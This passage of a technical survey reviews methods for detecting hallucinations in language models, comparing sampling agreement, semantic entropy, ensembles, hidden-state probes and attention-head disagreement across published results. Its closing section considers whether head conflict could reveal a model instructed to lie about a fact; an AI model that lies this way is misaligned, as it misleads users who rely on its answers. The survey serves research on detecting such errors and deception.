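Agreement is a weaker sign of accuracy on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course drew from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025). The questions came from GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science) and AIME (competition mathematics). The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all twelve conditions, but only between 0.20 and 0.59.

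Agreement among the largest model's samples was especially uninformative on GPQA. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 52% of all cases. Keeping only the high-agreement answers therefore barely helped. The same filter was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it wrote out its reasoning, cutting the error rate from 42% to 28%.

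### Counting meanings

Self-consistency needs answers that can be matched exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, also works for free text. The model answers the question ten times, and another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" would form one cluster, while "Sydney" would start another. The score is the entropy of the clusters:

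semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p, where p is each cluster's share of the answers

Suppose six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.3065 + 0.3612 + 0.2303 = 0.898 nats

The score would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.303, if they all differed. It also reflects how the minority divides. If the four other answers named four different cities, the score would rise to 1.228, although the majority would still have 60% of the votes. (This version counts answers. The main version weights them by their probabilities, and the two perform similarly.)

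Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's last hidden state. Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, but it depends on clustering the answers sensibly. In one case, the clustering treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a service's launch date, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation.

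### Asking separately trained models

All the samples come from one model, so they can't show whether another model trained on the same data would have learned something different. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) addressed this by training several copies of a network, usually five. Each copy starts from different random weights and gets the training data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the copies' probabilities.

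Disagreement between the copies is meant to estimate how much the training data left undetermined. If the data settle a question, all the copies should learn the same answer, and if they don't, the copies may learn different ones. Uncertainty in the world should not cause disagreement. For example, all five networks should give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) measures the disagreement by mutual information, as ASMI does with its masked passes.

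*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes ensembles as the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty in deep learning, although their advantage shrinks when the individual networks are well calibrated. Ensembles fail when their networks make the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that highly correlated networks give a narrow range of uncertainty even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

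Training five large language models for comparison would be extremely expensive, so people usually compare existing models, but those also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. On one benchmark, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had not disclosed any connection between the models.

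Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%.

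A correlation of 0.36 is realistic, because Gorbett and colleagues found that average between the errors of probes on models from the same family. They had trained the probes on the internal values of 15 open models to judge claims true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, but reduced the shared error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairing across families raised the shared error rate from 8.4% to 8.9%.

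Reading the models' internal values with probes didn't make their errors more independent either. The probes lowered the shared error rate to 9.1%, from 13.3% for the models' written verdicts, but only because they were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the verdicts.

### Why attention heads are not an ensemble

An ensemble works because each member is a complete predictor. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite a result that the error of an ensemble of decision trees depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how correlated their predictions are, so the members should be accurate individually and make different mistakes. A single attention head can't answer a question, so a model with 1,024 heads doesn't give 1,024 answers to compare. When a head that tracks the preceding word fails to support "Canberra", that doesn't count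 as disagreement about the answer.

Attention heads also learn together, and training optimises their combined prediction rather than the accuracy of each head. This can make their disagreement meaningless. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) show this problem in ensembles of image classifiers. They trained the networks in some ensembles separately, as is usual, and trained others jointly by optimising only the combined prediction. Five separately trained ResNet-18 networks together classified 68.1% of test images correctly, compared with 62.7% for five trained jointly. Separate training did better for all eight network designs they tried.

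To explain this, they split the ensemble's error into two parts:

ensemble's loss = members' average loss − diversity

If two networks shift their outputs by the same amount in opposite directions, their average loss and their diversity rise equally, and their combined prediction stays the same. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training produces this artificial diversity, and that it doesn't carry over to new data.

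When an ensemble averages its members' scores, their diversity measure is the same as D, the measure of conflict between heads' score lists described earlier, divided by the number of members. D can therefore be inflated in the same way. Here are two invented pairs of heads, with their contributions to Canberra's lead over Sydney:

| | Head A | Head B | Total | Probability of Canberra | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
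| Shared support | +1 | +1 | +2 | 88% | 0 |
| Opposed heads | +11 | −9 | +2 | 88% | 8.4 |

Both pairs give the same prediction and therefore the same training loss. Training on that loss alone doesn't favor either pair, so the large D in the second row may not indicate whether Canberra is right. This is an argument by analogy, because the experiments used whole networks and heads in a real model also affect later layers. But it shows why conflict between jointly trained parts must be interpreted differently from conflict between separate models.

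Heads in a layer also share their input, so if earlier layers have confused Australia with Austria, the heads may all support Vienna. A separately trained model would process the question from the beginning and might not make that mistake.

Sampled answers aren't independent either, because they all come from the same weights. More samples improve the estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but add no new evidence about which is true. Disagreement among samples at least means that the model may answer differently if asked again, while disagreement among heads has no such clear meaning.

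Random masking is closer to an ensemble, since each masked version of the model still makes a complete prediction. But ASMI's 40 versions share the same weights, so if a feed-forward block has stored a falsehood, all 40 may repeat it. Ensemble theory therefore gives little reason to expect that disagreement among heads predicts errors, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Errors that repeat

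Sampling can miss an error because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of one Llama model's hallucinations on SQuAD were identical across ten samples.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured how much this matters. They asked four models trivia questions from three datasets and took three answers to each question. If none of the three was correct, they counted the question as a hallucination. They called it "Flickering" if all three answers differed and a "Ghost" if at least two matched. In one Ghost, a model said three times that Masahito Noto, who plays football, plays baseball.

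Disagreement among the three answers separated Flickering errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For Ghosts, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, around or below chance.

An overall AUROC hides this difference because it is an average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of error is. For LLaDA, one of the four models, on TriviaQA, 77.4% of errors were Ghosts:

0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.609

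If only 30% of the errors had been Ghosts, the same detector would have scored 0.826.

Darshan and colleagues warn that the comparison is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by how much the answers agreed and then tested a detector that measures the same thing. With three samples, calling an error Flickering is almost the same as giving it the maximum disagreement score. The two quantities correlated at between −0.94 and −1.00, so the detector was bound to do well on one group and badly on the other.

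They therefore kept the same two groups but changed the detector. They first compared the wording of the full responses instead of the extracted answers, then compared the responses' meaning. Their strictest test used only one response at a time. This is possible for LLaDA and Dream because they are diffusion language models, which start with a masked response and fill it in over 128 steps. A classifier received a record of when each answer token settled and the model's confidence. The table gives the range of AUROC over models and datasets.

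| Signal | Ghost errors | Flickering errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Differences in wording | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Differences in meaning | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 | 0.08–0.26 |
| Record of one response (LLaDA and Dream) | 0.60–0.79 | 0.64–0.89 | 0.04–0.16 |

The gap shrinks but doesn't disappear. The middle two tests still measure variation among the same samples, so they are only partly independent. The last test is much better evidence. Its gap was statistically significant on all three datasets for LLaDA, but on only one for Dream, which was tested on far fewer questions. Ghost errors therefore seem harder to detect in general, not just by comparing samples, though the last test covers only two models of an unusual type.

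The frequency of Ghosts is less certain. They made up between 16% and 77% of errors, depending on the model and dataset, but a stricter test of whether two answers have the same meaning cut LLaDA's share on PopQA from 65% to 20%. The grading also counted some refusals as errors. In one "Ghost" from Llama-3.1-8B, all three responses said the model could not determine the answer.

The same question can produce a Ghost in one model and a Flickering error in another. When asked to name Dickens's final, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, 181 were Ghosts for LLaDA but Flickering for Dream, and only 17 were the reverse.

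### Do internal signals catch repeated errors?

Internal signals detect errors that a model repeats across samples better than sampling does, but not as well as they detect other errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested several detectors separately on these errors and on errors where the answers varied in meaning. The table gives AUROC averaged over four models and two datasets, SciQ (science questions) and TriviaQA.

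| | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same probe plus a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The semantic entropy result is circular in the same way as before. The hidden-state probes are a fairer test because they use only one answer. They do well on repeated errors, so the model's internal values must contain some information about these errors that repeated sampling doesn't reveal. But the probes lose some accuracy on a different dataset.

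The last row adds a second probe, trained on another model's hidden states as that model reads the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues expected this to help because repeated errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger, so it may know more of the answers, but a second model smaller than the first also helped. A 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ from 0.825 to 0.845. With a 72-billion-parameter second model, the best combination gave no weight to the answering model's hidden states.

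In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much less common as the models got bigger, while errors that repeated across samples stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling would therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models get bigger.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for repeated errors by testing how stable an answer is to small changes in the model's input. They compute the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to the model's weights that would make its answer more likely. They then add random noise to the input and compute it again. The score is

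size of the first gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients)

Liew and colleagues suggest that the model learned true facts from many different contexts, which makes them stable, but memorised some false ones from only a few. On questions where the model's five samples agreed, the score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Its advantage over the best competing score was about 0.12 on SQuAD but at most 0.03 on the other two datasets. They acknowledge that the method may also flag rare true facts, since a model may have memorised those in the same way. A misconception that appears in thousands of documents could look as stable as a fact.

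None of these experiments compares attention heads. ASMI provides the closest evidence because it found fragile answers among those to which a model gave high probability, and such answers would usually repeat if sampled again. However, ASMI did this only on some grounded datasets, and RAUQ rated many widespread misconceptions as safe. Researchers could test head disagreement directly by sampling each question many times, keeping only the errors that repeat, and checking whether heads disagree more on those errors than on correct answers that repeat just as often.

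### Errors about the world and errors about the text

The best method may also depend on where the model should have found the answer. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination is an answer that the training data don't support, such as a false claim about a person or details of a person who never existed. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text or adds something it doesn't contain. For example, if a document says that Google was founded in 2001, answering 1998 is an intrinsic hallucination, even though 1998 is correct.

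They tested six instruction-tuned models on extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations. For extrinsic hallucinations, they used questions about Wikipedia facts and invented entities. For intrinsic ones, they used passages that lacked the answer, contradicted common knowledge or contradicted themselves. They compared semantic entropy, based on ten samples, with RAUQ and several of its variants, which need only one answer.

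Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic hallucinations. A model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different answer each time, which sampling reveals. Semantic entropy did badly on intrinsic hallucinations, apparently because a contradictory passage leads the model to similar wrong answers across samples. For Qwen-2.5-7B on self-contradictory passages, it had an AUROC of 0.469, slightly worse than guessing, while RAUQ scored 0.709. A variation of RAUQ that uses average attention to the input, instead of attention to the preceding token, scored 0.722.

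This fits Kim and colleagues' experiments, where masking heads helped more on grounded questions than on closed-book ones. But attention may contribute less than it seems to, because Hajji and colleagues tuned α, which sets RAUQ's balance between probability and attention, on the same benchmarks they used to compare the methods. This gives RAUQ and its variations an advantage.

The variation that uses the input has another problem. A head's average weight per token on a 500-token input can't exceed 0.002, so the attention term almost vanishes from the formula. The first token's confidence is still its probability, but each later token's confidence is roughly α times its probability. The result is close to perplexity plus a penalty that rises with answer length, from zero for a single token towards ln(1/α). Perplexity alone scored only 0.504 on these passages, so much of the improvement to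 0.722 may come from answer length. The original RAUQ uses larger attention weights, but it can also penalise length.

Over all the datasets combined, the methods perform similarly, with an average AUROC across the six models of 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.79 for RAUQ. None of the RAUQ variations measures disagreement between heads, so their success supports attention as a signal of error, but not head disagreement specifically.

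### Costs and blind spots

The table compares the methods after any training. "Access to weights" means being able to run the model and read its internal values.

| Method | Passes per question | Access to weights | Labelled answers | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 5 to 40 full answers | No | No | Wrong answers that most samples share |
| Semantic entropy | About 10 full answers, plus comparisons of meaning | No, if it counts answers | No | Wrong answers that keep the same meaning |
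| Ensemble of separate models | One per model, often 5 | No | None for the score | Mistakes that the models share |
| Cross-head divergence | One answer | Yes | No | Errors where the heads attend to the same things; untested as an error detector for text |
| HeadEntropy | One answer | Yes | No | Errors where attention is concentrated |
| RAUQ | One answer | Yes | No | Widespread false beliefs |
| Sem-ASMI | One answer, plus 40 partial passes | Yes | No | Errors that many heads support; adds little on closed-book questions |
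| Hidden-state probe | One answer | Yes | Yes | Some repeated errors, and errors unlike those in its training data |
| Hidden-state probes on two models | One answer, plus one reading by the second model | Yes, to both | Yes | Mistakes that both models share |

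## Do heads add information, and does the signal hold on new data?

In principle, the outputs of separate heads can never contain less information than the hidden state or the token probabilities. Anyone who has them, along with the feed-forward outputs and the starting vector, can add everything up to get the final state and then compute the probabilities from it. Liang and colleagues describe a chain of four things a detector can read:

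component outputs → hidden state → token probabilities → meanings of sampled answers

Each item determines the next, but each step loses information. Summing the components loses what each one contributed, the output step loses the state's length by rescaling it, and grouping answers by meaning loses their wording.

Suppose two questions leave a model in exactly the same state, but its heads agreed on one and opposed each other on the other. If the model is right about the first question and wrong about the second, a detector that reads only the state can't distinguish them. The heads add information only if such cases occur. Liang and colleagues give an example where the division among heads does matter: determining whether a model took its answer from a document or from memory. The answer, such as "Canberra", can be the same either way.

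Separate heads contain extra information only compared with a detector that reads the residual stream in a few places, as most probes do. Each head computes its output from the residual stream, so someone with the model's weights and the stream at every layer and position could recompute every head's output.

### A test with nested probes

Liang and colleagues tested the chain on 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, PopQA (another set of factual questions) and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They trained four probes for each model. The first used eight features of 20 sampled answers, such as their semantic entropy. The second added ten features of the token probabilities, the third added one layer's hidden state at the answer's last token, and the fourth added measurements of the model's components. Each probe kept all the earlier features, so any gain comes from the new ones. The table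 gives AUROC for the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Features added | TriviaQA, Qwen tuned | TriviaQA, Qwen base | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen tuned | PopQA, Qwen base | PopQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
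| + hidden state | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| + components | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.913 |

The sampled answers alone account for most of the performance. The hidden state helps noticeably only for the tuned Qwen model, and the component features barely help. With MMLU included, adding the component features changed AUROC by between −0.005 and +0.009, with an average gain of 0.002. On MMLU, all four probes scored within 0.011 of each other.

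The larger probe also had the hidden state, so the tuned Qwen model's drop on PopQA, from 0.965 to 0.960, can't be due to the probe having less information. Extra features can make it harder for a probe to learn which ones matter. Liang and colleagues also distinguish between the information available and the information a particular probe can use.

This is at most weak evidence against reading heads separately, because the component features contain very little about individual heads. The appendix lists three kinds: how widely attention is spread, how much of it goes to the prompt instead of the generated text, and how much each layer changes the residual stream. The last covers a whole layer, including its feed-forward block. None of the three compares one head with another or includes the vector a head writes. Liang and colleagues also pooled the measurements in a way that loses detail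 about individual heads, and they describe the result as a lower bound on what the components contain.

The small gap therefore shows that coarse summaries of attention and layer updates add almost nothing to a probe that already has 20 sampled answers and a hidden state, but it doesn't show whether cross-head disagreement would add anything. The questions were also all closed-book, and Kim and colleagues found that on such questions their masking score added no information beyond the output probabilities. A test on grounded questions would be more likely to show that heads add information.

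A feature can predict errors well and still add little to other features. In one experiment, a probe predicted errors well using only the hidden-state directions that have little effect on the output step, but combining those directions with the rest of the state barely improved on the rest alone. Heads could be redundant in the same way, so a good AUROC for a head-based signal on its own doesn't show that the signal adds information.

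### One protocol, changing winners

A detector that works on one model or task may not work on another, even when researchers retrain it for each one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. Every detector scored the same generated answers, which GPT-4o-mini had labelled as right or wrong. The table gives the average AUROC of six detectors on question answering.

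| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND (hidden states) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PRISM (hidden states with a guiding prompt) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| ICR Probe (layer updates and attention) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Self-evaluation (the model judges its own answer) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
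| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

PRISM is the best detector on Llama-3.1-8B but scores below self-evaluation on both Qwen models. On summaries, no detector scored above 0.70 with any of the four models. Using internal values doesn't guarantee a better result. Across all tasks on Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that use them averaged 0.659, while those that use only probabilities averaged 0.665, because some internal methods did very badly.

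The weak detectors may be even worse than their reported scores. The main results contain more than 500 AUROC figures. About 30 are between 0.50 and 0.52, but none are below 0.50, where chance alone should have put some. The benchmark may therefore be counting reversed rankings as correct, which would turn a score of 0.45 into 0.55.

ICR Probe is the only one of the benchmark's 16 detectors that uses attention, and none of them compares heads. The benchmark also can't show whether a detector would work on unfamiliar data, because each trained detector was trained on part of the dataset its test questions came from.

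### Moving a detector to new data

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer among three datasets: 772 TruthfulQA questions in English, the same questions in Arabic, and a separate Arabic set called HalluScore. For six models, they measured how much the hidden states and attention changed between layers, then trained a small network on these measurements and token-probability statistics to detect wrong answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

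| Training data | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, detectors' scores fell more when the language changed than when the dataset changed within Arabic, but the results varied widely between models. With Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English scored 0.78 on Arabic, as good as one trained in Arabic. With Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, detectors trained in one of the two languages and tested in the other scored 0.43 in one direction and 0.44 in the other, both worse than guessing.

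Transfer may be harder in practice than these results suggest, for two reasons. In the cross-language tests, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features separately for the training and test data. This requires a batch of answers in the new language, which someone checking a single answer wouldn't have. The HalluScore results are also noisy because the models got so few of its questions right. Phi-4-mini's reported F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, matches that of a detector that flags all 206 test answers as wrong, if 197 of them were. The model's AUROC would then depend on only nine correct answers, so its rise from 0.57 to 0.72 with training on Arabic TruthfulQA could easily be chance.

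Other studies suggest that transfer depends heavily on the kind of task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained hidden-state probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though RAGTruth also includes summaries. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers based on individual neurons scored 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains such as law, science and code. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) got much better transfer with the same kind of classifier, such as 0.868 from trivia to biomedical questions, but all three of its datasets consist of factual questions and so differ less from one another.

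One possible explanation is that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) measured the direction in which the average hidden state moves when an answer is hallucinated. These directions were nearly at right angles between datasets and about seven times as similar within a dataset. The paper presents this as evidence for different kinds of hallucination. However, the questions in a dataset also share a prompt format and labelling rules, and a probe that had learned those would produce the same pattern.

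Detectors that measure uncertainty seem to transfer better to new data than those that read hidden states directly. *TriLens*, which uses the entropy of predictions at each layer, averaged 0.907 on the datasets it was trained on and 0.848 on others. SAPLMA, which reads hidden states, fell from 0.778 to 0.678. The HeadEntropy probe's performance also dropped less on new data than a hidden-state probe's did. This fits the idea that hidden-state probes overfit to a question's subject.

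The closest evidence on individual heads comes from image models. Wang and colleagues split the examples for each task in half and measured how each head departed from its normal behaviour on hallucinated words. The pattern of departures was similar in both halves, with a score between 0.757 and 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. The pattern therefore holds for new examples of the same task, but some of the departures reversed between captions and yes/no questions.

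### Word position as a shortcut

A detector can also fail on new data because it relies on something that merely accompanies errors. For example, image models tend to invent objects late in a caption, after they have mentioned the obvious ones. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict hallucinations from a word's position alone.

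They compared this with seven published detectors on 5,000 COCO photographs and six models. To measure how much a detector relied on position, they deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moves the mention nearer the start of the caption. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with text that didn't describe the image, which removes the content but keeps the mention in roughly the same place. Comparing the two changes gives the share of the drop in a detector's score that comes from position alone.

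| What the detector uses | Average AUROC | Drop due to position, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image | 0.813 | 93% |
| Attention to earlier words of the caption | 0.812 | 98% |
| Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | |
| Position | 0.797 | |
| Similarity to the image and prompt | 0.795 | 67% |
| Predictions read from the image patches | 0.762 | None |
| Similarity to image patches only | 0.732 | 20% |
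| Token entropy | 0.719 | |

The two attention scores outperformed position by less than 0.02, and position accounted for nearly all of their response to the deleted text. This may be because a head's attention is spread over more words as the caption gets longer, which leaves less for the image.

Chen and colleagues then replaced each photograph with a blank grey image but kept the caption. A detector that checks the caption against the photograph should become useless, but the attention scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B hardly changed. When they asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier and the attention scores fell almost to chance.

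Some of the other signals did add information. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that combined position with the two attention scores had a PR-AUC of 0.53, no clear improvement on position alone. Adding the three other internal scores raised it to 0.66, and adding two scores based on output probabilities raised it to 0.71.

Neither attention score compares heads, but the result makes it more plausible that word position explains part of the link between cross-head divergence and invented objects. Role-break detection uses the same two quantities, attention to the image and to the model's own earlier text, but keeps each head separate. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of COCO photographs, it reached 0.926, compared with 0.847 for position divided by caption length in Chen and colleagues' tests. The gap suggests that the heads provide information beyond position, although the two studies may have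 scored different words.

### Confidence, length and difficulty

Besides token position, a fair test has to rule out three other explanations for a detector's success: output confidence, answer length and question difficulty.

Kim and colleagues ran their residual test because an internal signal may only repeat the output's confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe on a model's activations just before it answered had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for a calibrated confidence score. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares its probe with two baselines. One includes the answer's log-probability and the model's stated confidence, and the other uses the wording and length of the question and answer.

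Response length alone can be a strong predictor of hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more complex detectors, because hallucinated answers tended to be longer. For one Llama model on RAGTruth, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of responses and 85% of the longest fifth. However, the uncertainty scores in that study did not consistently depend on length, so a detector doesn't necessarily rely on it.

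One way to check whether a signal merely tracks answer length is to compare right and wrong answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for four models and two datasets. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, so any remaining success must come from something else. *The First Token Knows* (2026) instead measured whether its confidence score still correlated with length after accounting for correctness. The correlation nearly vanished on PopQA, but for Llama on TriviaQA it only shrank from −0.23 to −0.18.

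Question difficulty is harder to remove. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) uses the term question-side shortcut for a detector's reliance on features of the question, such as its topic. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard one correctly once out of ten. A detector that gives every answer to the hard question the same high score, and every answer to the easy question the same low one, has the following results:

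| Wrong answer to | Right answer to | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Easy question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.5 (tie) |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.5 (tie) |
| Easy question | Hard question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.90 even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) avoids this by comparing only attempts at the same problem and then averaging over problems. Such a detector would score 0.50 on this measure. But the comparison needs at least one right and one wrong attempt at each problem, so it leaves out errors that the model makes every time, which sampling also misses.

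Another approach is to choose questions for which the model knows the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses questions about scientists that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gets wrong even though it can state the relevant facts when asked separately. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.518 and ICR Probe 0.573. SAPLMA reached 0.671 and the best method based on internal representations 0.730, so hidden states seem to contain some sign of an error even when the model knows the facts.

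## Could internal disagreement expose confabulation or deception?

Most of the detectors described so far treat all wrong answers alike, whether the model is guessing or has the right answer available and gives a false one. Heads might conflict in either situation, but for different reasons, and the evidence on each comes from different experiments.

### Guesses and learned mistakes

An irrelevant detail such as the random seed might determine a confabulated answer, either because heads favouring different answers nearly cancel out or because no head contributes much. The table compares these two cases with a learned mistake, for a model choosing between Sydney and Melbourne as the capital of Australia. The invented numbers show how much each head raises Sydney's score relative to Melbourne's.

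| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Sydney's lead | Probability of Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | +3.0 | −2.9 | 0 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Hardly any evidence | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Learned mistake | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 | 98% |

In the first two rows, the model answers with each city about half the time, so semantic entropy would flag both. Comparing heads would flag only the first. In the last row, the heads agree, and neither method would detect anything wrong.

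If a model's answer changes with the random seed, its output probabilities must already be spread over several answers. Conflict among heads would then add little information, though measuring it might take less compute than sampling. Head conflict would be more useful for detecting confabulations that depend on a detail of the prompt. A model might give Sydney 95% with one wording of a question and Melbourne 95% with another, and so look confident both times. The random-masking experiments are discouraging, because on closed-book questions they gave no information about errors beyond the output probabilities.

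### A refusal that fails

One study traces how a model comes to invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced its feed-forward neurons with about 30 million learned features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then followed how the features raise or lower one another when someone asks about a person:

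1. Any question in chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens them.
3. A familiar name activates "known name" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it had no record of such a person. For Michael Jordan, it said basketball. When the researchers activated the features for known names and answers during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

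The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for the Jordan question. Substantially suppressing them made the "can't answer" features recover, and eventually the model refused to answer. This looks like confabulation, although the model might name the same paper every time, in which case the answer would not be arbitrary.

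Conflict in this circuit is not a reliable sign of error. On the Batkin question, features related to sports pushed the model to name a sport, but the refusal features outweighed them, and the model correctly declined to answer despite the conflict. On the Karpathy question, the model went wrong because one side had been suppressed. Similarly, Qwen produced wrong plus and minus signs when nothing opposed them.

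The study examines features rather than heads, and its method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show whether heads disagreed. Heads may well be involved, since in other models the internal signal for an unknown name disrupts heads that normally carry facts about a name to the last token. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they had to change features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. For example, activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question.

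### Why a lie might involve conflict

A model that lies has the right answer available, so its heads have more to disagree about. Suppose someone instructs a model to lie about Australia's capital. Some heads might retrieve Canberra as usual, while others respond to the instruction and raise the probability of Sydney. If both contributions reach the output, comparing the heads would reveal a conflict that isn't visible in the text.

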